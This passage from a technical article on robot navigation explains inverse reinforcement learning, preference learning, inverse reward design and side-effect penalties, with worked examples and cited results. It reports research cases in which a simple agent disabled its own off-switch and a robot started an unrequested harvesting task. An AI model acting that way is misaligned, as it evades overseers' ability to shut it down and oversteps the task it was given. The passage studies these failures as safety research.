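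### Which cases fit, and what would settle the others

| Case | Best-supported cause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh kerb ramp | Omitted concern | Inference from where the robot waited |
| People stepping aside | Omitted concern | Inference from complaints |
| Chicago bus shelters | Unknown, probably perception or map | Inference from footage |
| Tallinn red light | Perception | Starship's account |
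| Tempe | Perception and human supervision, with an omitted concern in the braking rules | NTSB findings |
| Cruise | Perception, then an unsuitable rule | Recall report and Exponent |
| Waymo's school bus recall | Two concerns in the wrong order | Waymo's recall report |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Remote worker's wrong answer | NTSB preliminary findings |
| Los Angeles fire | Outdated map, and an omitted concern on open streets | Police warning and inference |

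None of these accounts establishes that a robot injured someone by passing too close to save distance, the failure most directly expected from the geometry of shortest paths. Designers probably prevent much of it with planning penalties near obstacles, safety filters and low speeds. Other kinds of failure are also more likely to be reported. A broken shelter gets filmed, and the law may require a crash to be reported, but nobody records it when someone steps into the road to let a robot pass. When ERR News asked, Estonia's accident register contained no casualties from delivery robots, although the official responsible warned that some incidents might have gone unreported.

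To settle a disputed case, an investigator would need the vehicle's log of what it detected, the routes it considered and their scores, and any messages to or from remote staff. The investigator could then correct the detections and rerun the planner to see whether the robot would still wait at the ramp with an accurate record of the person there.

Companies can disclose a good deal without publishing their code. Waymo, for example, described the two competing priorities in a few sentences of its recall report. More cities now require operators to share data on where their robots go, Tu reports, but a position log can't show that a pedestrian had to step off the kerb. To document the complaints about pavements, operators would have to count those encounters from the robots' camera footage.

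## Learning costs from the routes and choices people make

A designer can try to infer the weights for length, clearance and other concerns from what people do, instead of choosing them by hand. If people regularly walk 2 m further to stay out of a loading bay, their routes suggest how much avoiding it is worth to them, even if none of them could put a number on it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* takes recorded routes and searches for weights that make those routes sensible, which is the reverse of ordinary planning, where the weights are given and the planner searches for a route.

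Many sets of weights fit the same routes. For example, if every weight is zero, all routes have the same cost, so any route a person takes is optimal. A useful method therefore needs a criterion for choosing one set of weights over the others.

### From routes to weights

In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed modelling people's behaviour by matching its totals. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a study of taxi drivers, gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of motorway and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model of that driver should do the same on average for the same trips. But in the same example, the model could match these totals by avoiding motorways and bridges on every trip except one and driving in circles on that one.

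The same researchers propose a remedy in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). From the models that match people's totals, the researchers choose the one with the highest *entropy*, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly over the possible routes, because it adds no preference that the totals don't require.

Let $P_i$ be the probability of route i, $f_i$ the list of its feature totals, and $\tilde f$ the average totals of the routes people took. The problem is to maximise

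$$-\sum_i P_i \ln P_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i P_i f_i = \tilde f, \quad \sum_i P_i = 1$$

Give each feature's condition a multiplier, collected in the list θ, and give the last condition a multiplier μ. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $P_i$ is zero:

$$-\ln P_i - 1 - \theta \cdot f_i - \mu = 0$$

Solving for $P_i$ gives

$$P_i = \frac{e^{-\theta \cdot f_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta \cdot f_j}}$$

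The product θ·f is the route's cost, so a route's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises. Two routes with equal costs are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides a route's probability by about 2.7.

To find the weights, the software makes the recorded routes as probable as it can. The slope of their log-probability turns out to be the model's average feature totals minus people's, so each update is

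$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(f_{\text{model}} - \tilde f)$$

where η is again the step size. If the model's routes contain more left turns than people's routes do, the cost of a left turn rises and the model makes fewer of them in the next round. The updates stop when the totals match. On a road map, where each turn has a certain result, this search has no false peaks to get stuck on.

### One choice is not enough

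Suppose people can take either of two routes across a yard. Route A is 10 m long with 4 units of exposure to danger, such as seconds spent near moving forklifts. Route B is 12 m long with 1 unit. Eighty per cent of people choose B. Call the weight on length a and the weight on exposure b. B is four times as likely as A, so

$$e^{(10a + 4b) - (12a + b)} = 4$$

and therefore

$$3b - 2a = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

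This is one equation with two unknowns, so more than one pair of weights satisfies it. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.53, avoiding a unit of exposure justifies a detour of 5.3 m. If a is 1 and b is 1.13, it justifies a detour of only 1.1 m. Only a robot with the first pair would take a 3 m detour to avoid one unit. Collecting more people's choices between A and B would estimate the 80% more precisely but wouldn't determine which pair is right.

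The update rule still produces an answer, but it can be a strange one. If both weights start at zero, the model splits people evenly between the routes and predicts an average length of 11 m, while people's actual average is 11.6 m. The rule therefore lowers the weight on length below zero and settles at a = −0.21 and b = 0.32, as if people liked walking farther. If a designer forbids negative weights, the same procedure sets the weight on length to zero, as if length didn't matter.

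A second pair of routes is enough to solve for a and b, provided it trades length against exposure at a different rate from the first. Suppose route C is 10 m with 3 units of exposure, route D is 15 m with 1 unit, and people split evenly between them. The two routes must then have equal costs, so 2b = 5a. Combined with the first equation, this gives a = 0.25 and b = 0.63, which means that avoiding one unit of exposure is worth an extra 2.5 m of travel.

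A planner needs only the ratio between the weights to pick the best route. Their overall size describes how consistently people choose, with larger weights meaning more consistent choices. If both weights were twice as large, the exchange rate would stay at 2.5 m, but 94% of people would take route B.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues built the method to model drivers. They recorded 25 taxi drivers for about three months, collecting about 13,000 trips and more than 100,000 miles of driving. Their map had over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 totals, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns.

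Ziebart and colleagues then gave the model the start and end of trips it had not seen, and counted how often its most likely route shared at least 90% of its distance with the driver's. They report 53.0% for the maximum-entropy method, 43.1% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route, and 50.8% for a model that applied the exponential rule to each turn instead of to whole routes. Applying the rule turn by turn distorts the probabilities. If three routes have the same cost and two of them begin with the same turn, the turn-based model gives those two 25% each and the third 50%, instead of a third each.

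*Navigate Like a Cabbie* reports that the share of matches rose to 61.0% when the researchers added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate cost for each road segment, and trained on more of the trips. These figures measure how well the model predicts taxi drivers. The researchers did not test whether an ordinary driver would be happier or safer on a taxi driver's route.

### Google Maps

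Fifteen years later, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applied the same idea to the world's roads. It used a map of about 200 million road segments and trained on 110 million trips recorded over two weeks.

The exponential rule requires a sum over every possible route, which is slow on a map of this size. Barnes and colleagues reduced the computation by considering all routes only for the first few road segments and assuming the single lowest-cost route after that. A horizon of ten segments gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the full method. They also divided the world into regions and learned separate costs for each, because weights learned in one region predicted drivers' routes less well in another.

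The baseline was a hand-tuned system that started from predicted travel time and added penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's exactly.

| System | Exact matches, driving worldwide |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% |
| Learned costs | 49.6% |

Barnes and colleagues describe this as a 15.9% relative improvement over the hand-tuned system, which is a gain of about 7 percentage points. Half of all trips still don't match. For mopeds and scooters, which they tested in fewer cities, the relative improvement was 24.1%.

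Much of the gain came from adding a neural network and a separate cost for every road segment. In nine test cities, the hand-tuned system matched 42.7% of car trips. Learning one set of weights for the listed features raised this to 45.5%, and the two additions raised it to 50.3%. The separate costs let the system correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate. The gate was never closed and drivers used the road, so the learned cost cancelled the error.

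Learning costs from people's routes could also help with the outdated maps behind some of the navigation failures described earlier. If the model keeps predicting trips over a bridge that nobody drives over, each update raises the bridge's cost. But this correction applies only to that bridge and needs enough trips nearby to show that people avoid it.

The recordings came from people using the app's navigation, so some of them were probably following its directions. The learned costs could therefore partly reproduce Google's earlier recommendations. Barnes and colleagues note that drivers often took a route that was not among the handful the app offers, which limits this effect.

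### Asking people to compare, and letting them push

Recorded routes are only one way for people to show what they want. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a formula that covers several. A person picks an option c from a set C of options, with probability

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

where r is the reward the person gives an option and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. For a recorded route, C is every route the person could have taken. For a *pairwise comparison*, C contains just the two routes that the person is shown. If reward is minus cost and β is 1, a survey in which 80% of people prefer route B to route A gives the same equation as before, 3b − 2a = ln 4.

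Comparisons are useful because the designer can choose which routes people compare. After getting an answer about A and B, the designer can ask about C and D to distinguish between possible weights. The pair can also include a route too dangerous to drive, such as one that passes a toddler at 10 cm, because the robot only has to show it in simulation. However, as described earlier, people making comparisons may reward a robot for reaching a promising place as if it had finished the job.

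In a *physical correction*, a person pushes the robot onto a different path. Suppose the robot on the 10 m trip is about to touch the pillar, and a person walking beside it pushes it outward until it has half a metre of clearance. The new path is 21 cm longer, so she values half a metre of clearance at 21 cm of driving or more, which is at least 0.42 m of driving per metre of clearance. A planner using a rate of 0.42 would clear the pillar by 24 cm. If she could have pushed the robot to any distance and half a metre was exactly what she wanted, the rate is higher, about 0.53. The rate the robot should learn from the push therefore depends on which other paths she could have pushed it onto.

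In 2017 Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues used a simple rule to make a robot arm learn from such pushes. The rule has the same form as the update for routes, with the robot's planned path in place of the model's average and the corrected path in place of people's. The robot can learn immediately from one push, but it may also learn something the person didn't intend. If moving the robot away from the pillar also took it off a carpet, the rule would change the cost of carpet too.

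### Yes-or-no answers from a robot's camera

In *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) learned a reward from a robot's camera images. People answered five questions about each frame of the recordings, such as whether the robot could turn left, whether it could speed up, and whether it was in danger or driving badly. The software used the answers to rank the available speeds and turns, with the human driver's choice first or, in dangerous frames, a safer one. It then fitted a reward to the rankings, treating each ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining option.

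The annotations covered about 107,000 frames from existing recordings and about 33,000 new frames. Reusing each answer until the scene changed made the annotation work manageable. The researchers tested the reward on a wheeled robot in three places, with ten trials for each method. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without a collision.

| Place | Planner with lidar | Policy, hand-written reward | Policy, HALO reward | Same planner with HALO, without lidar |
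|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor crossing | 80% | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Pavement in low light | 100% | 10% | 90% | 70% |
| Corridor with glass walls | 0% | 0% | 80% | 40% |

The clearest result came from the corridor, where lidar, a laser scanner, failed to detect the glass. Ten trials are too few to say much about the smaller differences. The learning method mattered as much as the reward, since a second method trained on the same HALO reward succeeded in only 10%, 70% and 10% of trials.

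Seneviratne and colleagues report that the robot sometimes avoided an obstacle, then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of the camera's view. The robot also didn't seem to account for its own width, probably because the recordings came from robots of different sizes. When it failed to avoid something, the researchers often couldn't tell why.

### Preferences written by rules

*SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also learned a reward from comparisons, but software made them. The software used fixed rules to label 2,000 pairs of short recordings of a simulated robot in a crowd. It ranked a recording without a collision above one with a collision, at a strength of 0.9 out of 1. If both or neither had a collision, it ranked the recording with more progress toward the goal higher, at a strength of 0.7, adjusted slightly for how long the robot had been dangerously close to people.

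The adjustment cannot exceed 0.08, so a recording in which the robot gained an extra centimetre towards the goal is always preferred to one in which it kept its distance from people, with a strength of at least 0.62. The rules are a proxy objective that ranks progress above personal space, and a reward learned from them will have the same ranking.

Chen and colleagues used three standard methods for learning from recorded data to test the reward in 500 simulated cases with six pedestrians. The table shows the share of cases in which the robot reached its goal.

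| Learning method | Hand-written reward | Reward from people's comparisons | SPLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.4% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| CQL | 36.4% | 82.6% | 95.4% |
| TD3BC | 82.4% | 62.2% | 90.6% |

SPLC's reward was the most consistent of the three. In the first row, though, its lead over the hand-written reward was six cases out of 500, which could be chance. As in Soualhi and colleagues' tests, the measures were close to what the reward already encourages, and nobody rated the robot's behaviour. With SPLC, the robot still hit someone in 4.6% to 7.4% of cases.

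The recordings came from a robot that collided in 23.6% of its runs, but the policies trained on them collided far less often. A robot that learns from comparisons can do better than its examples because comparisons can rank bad driving below good driving.

### Terrain and shared corridors

Karnan's doctoral dissertation, *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), applies learned preferences to terrain. An operator ranks a few terrain types, such as pavement above grass and grass above bushes. The robot learns to recognise terrain by linking how the ground looks to readings from its motion and touch sensors, so nobody has to label thousands of pictures.

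With this method, called STERLING, the robot succeeded in all five trials in every environment tested, as did a version trained on human labels. When the operator decided that grass was as good as pavement, the robot changed its route without relearning the terrains. It also completed a 3-mile trail with two manual interventions.

A second method, PATERN, extends the operator's ranking to ground the operator never ranked. If a pebble path is new to the robot but feels like concrete, the robot ranks it the same as concrete. This is a sensible guess about comfort and grip, but it would be a poor one for a newly planted flower bed, which may feel just like bare soil.

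Karnan also worked on how robots move among people, and helped record human operators steering robots around a university campus. HALO later used these recordings. In a user study, participants generally preferred a robot that combined a conventional planner with a policy trained to imitate people over a robot that used either one alone.

### Routes that people would not want copied

All of these methods assume that what people do is a fair guide to what they want from a robot, but people also take risks. In a survey of 21 student drivers in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, 11 liked exceeding the speed limit and five disliked it. Maximum-entropy learning matches people's feature totals, so if they habitually speed, or squeeze past others with 10 cm to spare, a robot using the learned model will too. Squeezing past may be worse when a robot does it, because a person can apologise and weighs much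 less than a 227 kg robot.

People's occasional lapses do less damage than their habits. In the yard, one person in five takes the more dangerous route, but a planner with the learned weights takes the safer one every time. Habits are harder to remove. A designer can discard bad recordings, as Barnes and colleagues did with trips that contained loops or poor position data, but only if someone recognises that they are bad. For risks the designer can identify, a hard limit such as the legal speed limit works whatever the weights are.

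People may also have good reasons for their routes that the recording doesn't show. Only six of the 21 students said they would take the same route between two familiar places in every situation the survey described, including rush hour and fresh snow. A model without data on snow will attribute drivers' choices to some other feature of the roads they avoided. Recording the circumstances helps, and in the taxi study, adding the time, day and traffic raised the share of correctly predicted turns from 91.0% to 93.2%.

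### Concerns with no feature, and dangers nobody met

The update rule compares routes only by their totals for the features the designer listed. Suppose the designer listed only length and exposure to forklifts, and people avoid route A across the yard because its floor is wet. The software will attribute their avoidance entirely to forklift exposure, so elsewhere the robot will make long detours around forklifts and drive straight over wet floors.

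Learning features from camera images, as HALO does, reduces the dependence on a designer's list, and a separate cost for each place can capture a concern that nobody named. But HALO's designers couldn't always tell what their network had learned, and a cost attached to a floor in one building doesn't carry over to another. Andreea Bobu and colleagues suggested a more cautious approach in 2020. Their robot estimates how well its features explain a person's correction, and learns less from the correction when the fit is poor. This works when the missing concern leads people to behave in ways the robot's features can't explain, but in the yard exposure explains their choices well.

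Even when a model has a feature for a danger, the danger may be too rare to appear in the data. Suppose one trip in 100,000 meets a fallen power cable. Ziebart and colleagues' 13,000 taxi trips would probably contain none. The total for "cables crossed" would then be zero for both the drivers and the model, so the update would leave the cost of a cable at its initial value. Google's 110 million trips would contain about 1,100 such encounters, but they would be scattered over 200 million road segments. A model with a separate cost for each segment would not learn the danger of cables from them either, though a model with one cable feature shared across segments might.

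The starting values of the penalties therefore matter. Barnes and colleagues began with hand-tuned penalties and let the data adjust them, so a designer's penalty stays in place where there is no evidence against it. Designers can also supply the missing examples of unsafe driving. HALO's existing recordings showed almost nothing but good driving, so about 100 of its new ones stop just before a collision or other unsafe behaviour.

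### Being wrong about what people could have done

A choice is informative only relative to the options a person had. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes to pay more. They call this error about her options *choice set misspecification*.

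In navigation the mistake can turn a preference upside down. Suppose a nurse can take a corridor that is 30 m long and passes six people, or one that is 40 m long and passes nine. She takes the first, which is both shorter and emptier. The robot doesn't know about the second corridor. It believes that she could have gone through a staff door instead, a route of 20 m that passes one person, but the door was locked. From the robot's point of view, she chose a longer and busier route over a better one. With a the weight on length and b the weight on people passed, her choice looks likelier than not only if

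$$10a + 5b < 0$$

so at least one weight must be negative. A robot that starts with both weights at zero will make both negative, and will then seek out long routes through crowds.

Freedman and colleagues tested how much damage such errors do, using simulated people and robots on small grids with patches of lava to avoid. They measured how much less reward the robot got, under the true objective, than a robot that knew the person's real options.

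| What the robot got wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|
| It missed some of the person's options and imagined others, but the best option was available to the person | −0.001 |
| It included all of the person's options and imagined a better one | 0.228 |
| It missed some of the person's options and imagined a better one | 2.059 |

The nurse's case belongs in the last row. The average loss there comes from a few runs with very large losses, since the median loss was zero in every row. Each row covers only 24 runs in a toy world, and the researchers drew most of the options at random, so the figures show that the error can be severe but not how common it is.

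They advise assuming too many options rather than too few. If the robot also knew about the 40 m corridor, it would see that the nurse had rejected a longer route. The weights that best fit her choice would then correctly penalise length, but they would still reward passing people because the set of options would still include the imagined staff door.

The robot can also check its list of the options a person had. If the person does something not on the list, the list is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on a safe default. The robot could also ask the nurse why she didn't use the staff door, or look up whether the door was locked. A designer can avoid most of the problem by asking people to compare two routes, because the options they chose between are then on record.

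## Filling in preferences nobody stated

A robot can learn a preference from people's routes, comparisons or pushes only if the preference affected at least one of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrates what such learning can miss with a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and no designer can list every such accident in advance.

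The robot therefore has to get the missing preferences from somewhere else. Researchers have tried inferring them from the situation in which the designer wrote the reward, and from the state of the room before the robot touched anything. They have also tried using a general penalty for changing things, and using language and vision models.

### Reading a reward in its original setting

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about the true reward, not as its definition. In the paper's example, a designer expects her robot to encounter grass and dirt paths, so she rewards it for reaching its target quickly and staying off the grass. Later the robot encounters lava. Her test site had no lava, so adding a huge lava penalty to her reward would not have changed the robot's behaviour there. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence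 that she doesn't mind lava.

Let $w$ be a candidate for the true weights, $\tilde w$ the weights that the designer wrote, and $\tilde M$ the setting she wrote them for. The routes that $\tilde w$ produces in that setting have average feature totals $\tilde\phi$. The probability that $w$ is right is then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

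P(w) is the probability of w before the robot takes the written reward into account. The exponential is large when the designer's routes score well under w, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written. Dividing by it removes the advantage of weights that give all routes a high score.

No route in the original setting crosses lava, so the formula always multiplies the weight on lava by zero, and the robot remains as uncertain about that weight as it was at the start. It becomes more certain about the weight on grass, because the designer's reward led it onto dirt where both grass and dirt were available.

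Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a set of small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that applied the formula and then planned cautiously entered lava in fewer runs than robots that took the written reward literally.

In a harder version, the designer had no category for lava, and the robot received 50 sensor readings for each cell instead of a terrain label. The cautious robot still avoided lava more often than the literal one. Both did worse when the designer used a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as the target.

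### Planning for the average or the worst

The robot's uncertainty about lava affects its route only if the planner takes that uncertainty into account. Suppose a shortcut gains 2 points over the long way round but crosses one lava cell, and the weight on lava is equally likely to be 0, −1 or −3.

| Weight on lava | Score of the shortcut | Score of the long way round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
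| −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0 |
| Worst case | −1 | 0 |

A robot crosses the lava if it plans for the average but goes around it if it plans for the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the worst case because planning for the average amounts to using a single set of weights and ignoring the uncertainty about them.

The result depends on which weights the designer considers possible. If she leaves out −3, the shortcut's worst score is 1 and even the cautious robot takes it. Training provides no evidence about lava, so the robot's caution comes entirely from the designer's assumptions.

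Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises. If an unfamiliar object could be worth −1, 0 or 10, its average value is 3, but the robot avoids it because it plans for the −1. A delivery robot that has never seen a newly built ramp might keep taking the long way round for the same reason.

Rewards are relative, so comparing worst cases also requires a fixed reference point. In the table, this is the long way round, which scores 0 under every weight. If a designer instead sets the robot's starting position to 0, a very uncertain robot will stay where it is. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the average training behaviour to 0, which makes an uncertain robot fall back on what it did in training.

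The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the robot's features. If the robot describes terrain only by the amounts of red, green and blue in an image, probably no set of weights matches what people want, so all the candidate rewards that the formula compares would be wrong.

### A separate reward for each place

A single reward for several buildings can take many rounds of tuning, since a change that corrects the robot's route in one building may spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate reward for each setting. Their software treats each reward as evidence about the same true weights and multiplies the probabilities:

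$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i)$$

For example, suppose the robot takes a good route across a lobby if the designer penalises one close pass as much as anywhere from 1 to 3 m of driving. In a hospital ward, any value from 2 to 6 m works. A designer who tunes one reward for both places has to find a value between 2 and 3 m. If she tunes a separate reward for each, she can choose 1.5 m for the lobby and 5 m for the ward. The software then gives most weight to values between 2 and 3 m, because only those produce good routes in both places.

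Ratner and colleagues tested this with people recruited online, who set the weights with sliders. Thirty worked on grid maps and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Everyone tried both methods. Averaged over the two studies, setting separate rewards took 51.4% less time, and participants rated its ease 84.6% higher. The separate rewards also led to 69.8% less *regret* (the gap between the reward a robot gets and the most it could have got) in new settings.

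The researchers showed participants the path the robot should reproduce, so the studies measured how easily people can turn a known preference into numbers. They didn't test whether a designer would remember to include a preference in the first place, such as avoiding the vase.

The advantage also depended on the maps. Separate rewards helped when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. When each map contained only two, or all five, the methods performed about equally well. The time saved was statistically clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

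If a hazard appears on none of the maps, its weight stays as uncertain as lava's. Ratner and colleagues' robot plans with the average of the inferred weights, so it would take the shortcut in the case above.

### Evidence left in the room

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) describe how a robot can infer a person's preferences from the state of a room. In their example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. The vase is still intact although Alice has been walking around the room, which suggests that she cares about it, since she might well have broken it otherwise.

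Let $s_0$ be the state in which the robot finds the room and θ a candidate for Alice's weights. The probability of finding the room in that state is

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{possible pasts}} p(\text{past},\, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

The sum covers every sequence of actions that could have led to $s_0$. As in inverse reinforcement learning, the software assumes that Alice usually picks actions with a high reward. It searches for the weights that make the observed room most probable, then adds them to the task the designer stated.

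The strength of the evidence depends on how many chances Alice had to break the vase. Suppose someone who doesn't care would break it on one crossing in ten. After one crossing, the vase would be intact 90% of the time, so finding it intact is very weak evidence that she cares. After 50 crossings, it would be intact only 0.5% of the time, so an intact vase is strong evidence that she has been avoiding it.

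Shah and colleagues used small grids to compare the method with two penalties. One penalised any change in the room's features since the robot arrived. The other, relative reachability, penalised actions that put other states out of reach.

| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
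| Avoid a vase and a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with a battery without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that was never on Alice's way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the second test, the robot penalised for any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The last test shows the main weakness of inferring preferences from the room. Alice would not have gone near this vase whether or not she cared about it, so the robot gave it a weight near zero and drove over it. When the researchers told the robot to treat every starting place for Alice as equally likely, it considered paths on which she could have broken the vase and avoided it.

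In the apple test, the robot found two apples in a basket and started harvesting more, although nobody had asked it to. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this may be undesirable, since a robot could carry out a task it had inferred instead of the one it was given.

The method needed features chosen by hand and an exact model of how actions change the room. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) introduces a version that learns its features and simulates backwards in time from the observed state. It acknowledges that information from the observed state cannot completely replace a stated reward. In navigation, the approach would miss many courtesies because they leave no trace. An untrodden flower bed beside a busy path suggests that people walk round it, but an empty corridor doesn't show that people avoid walking between two others who are talking.

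### A price on changing things

A designer can also penalise the robot for disturbing its surroundings, whatever they are. The rationale is that people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them, so an arbitrary change is more likely to be bad than good. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the robot a total reward at each step of

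$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here r is the task reward, s is the state of the world, s′ is a *baseline* state, d measures the harmful difference between the two states, and β is the weight on the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues want a robot to go round a vase but still break eggs when someone asks for an omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty is larger than the reward gained by breaking the vase to save a few seconds, but smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

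A simple choice for d is to apply the full penalty whenever the robot can no longer get back to the baseline. But after breaking one vase, the robot would face no further penalty for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* measures how many states the robot has put out of reach:

$$d(s;\, s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\; 0\big)$$

S is the set of all possible states. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the robot can get from s to x and 0 if it can't.

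Two vases, each intact or broken, have four possible states. With both intact, the robot can reach all four. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 0.75. But the penalty levels off quickly as the damage grows. With a hundred vases, breaking one still gives a penalty of 0.5, and breaking them all gives almost exactly 1.

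Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties on the puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) described earlier, in which the fastest route traps a box in a corner. On a slightly longer route, the robot pushes the box sideways and can push it back later. The simple penalty is at its maximum for both routes, because the robot can't restore the exact starting state after either one. Even if it pushes the box back, it ends up on the other side of the box. Relative reachability penalises the corner more heavily, because a box stuck there rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else. In their experiments, the simple penalty failed with every baseline they tested, while relative reachability succeeded with a suitable baseline.

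### Preserving the ability to do something else

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, base their penalty on how an action affects what else the robot could achieve. They supply a set of auxiliary rewards that stand for other goals. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the robot could earn from auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, compares these amounts with what the robot could earn after doing nothing (∅):

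$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the robot could earn 10 from each of two auxiliary rewards after doing nothing. Pushing the box into the corner changes these amounts to 4 and 9, while pushing it sideways changes them to 9 and 10.5. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues normally used, the penalty is 0.23 for the corner and 0.05 for the sideways push. If the sideways route takes two more steps, discounting at 0.996 per step lowers the goal's reward of 1 by less than 0.01. The robot therefore takes the longer route.

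The auxiliary rewards don't have to reflect anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough to prevent side effects in their grids. They suggest that goals are correlated, because an action that wrecks the surroundings makes many goals harder to achieve.

The designer still has to choose λ, which sets the weight of the disturbance penalty relative to the task reward. When λ was above 1, the robot never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the run and reduced every auxiliary amount to zero, so the net reward for arriving was 1 − λ, which is negative. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the robot does its job.

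*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ automatically while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Like the limits on average harm discussed earlier, this limit still allows individual bad trips.

### The trouble with choosing a baseline

A penalty for change depends on what the designer compares the world with, and each obvious choice of baseline can cause bad behaviour.

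If the baseline is the world as it was when the robot started, the robot has a reason to prevent changes that people make. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, a sushi dish travels along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. The robot takes it off the belt because the starting state can't be restored once the customer has eaten the sushi.

The baseline can instead be the world as it would have been if the robot had never acted, but then the robot may undo its own good work. Suppose the designer rewards it for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. After collecting the reward, the robot may put the vase back on the belt to remove that deviation.

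Both research groups favour a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is then penalised only once for rescuing the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. But comparing only a single step misses delayed effects. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the simplest version of their robot disabled its own off-switch, because the shutdown it prevented would have come later. The remedy is to simulate several steps ahead, both after the action and after doing nothing, with the robot idle from then on.

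A more serious flaw of the stepwise baseline for navigation is that it never penalises doing nothing. A robot waiting on a kerb ramp, like the one in Pittsburgh, could block a wheelchair user indefinitely without being penalised for disturbing its surroundings. Stopping can also be dangerous, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box.

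These penalties also miss brief harms. On the 10 m trip past a person, brushing her sleeve leaves every state as reachable as before, so relative reachability adds no penalty for it. Turner and colleagues' penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, and neither method distinguishes changes that people want from changes they don't. The robots with penalties therefore treated putting a battery in the train as a disturbance and failed Shah and colleagues' battery test.

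### From a photograph and a sentence to weights

Language and vision models can supply preferences that a robot has no other record of, because they are trained on what people have written about things like fragile glass and sleeping patients. The software turns this general knowledge into weights or hard limits for the planner. For example, a request to keep away from people can raise the weight on distance from them, and an instruction never to drive on the flower bed can become a forbidden zone on the cost map.

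*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that sets weights in three steps. A vision model looks at an image from the robot's camera and lists the type of room, the lighting, the objects, their approximate distances and whether anyone is present. A language model combines this list with the user's request and writes a rule in plain English, which people can read and edit. Before each update of the weights, another language model picks the rules that fit the present scene and produces four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance from objects, distance from people and speed.

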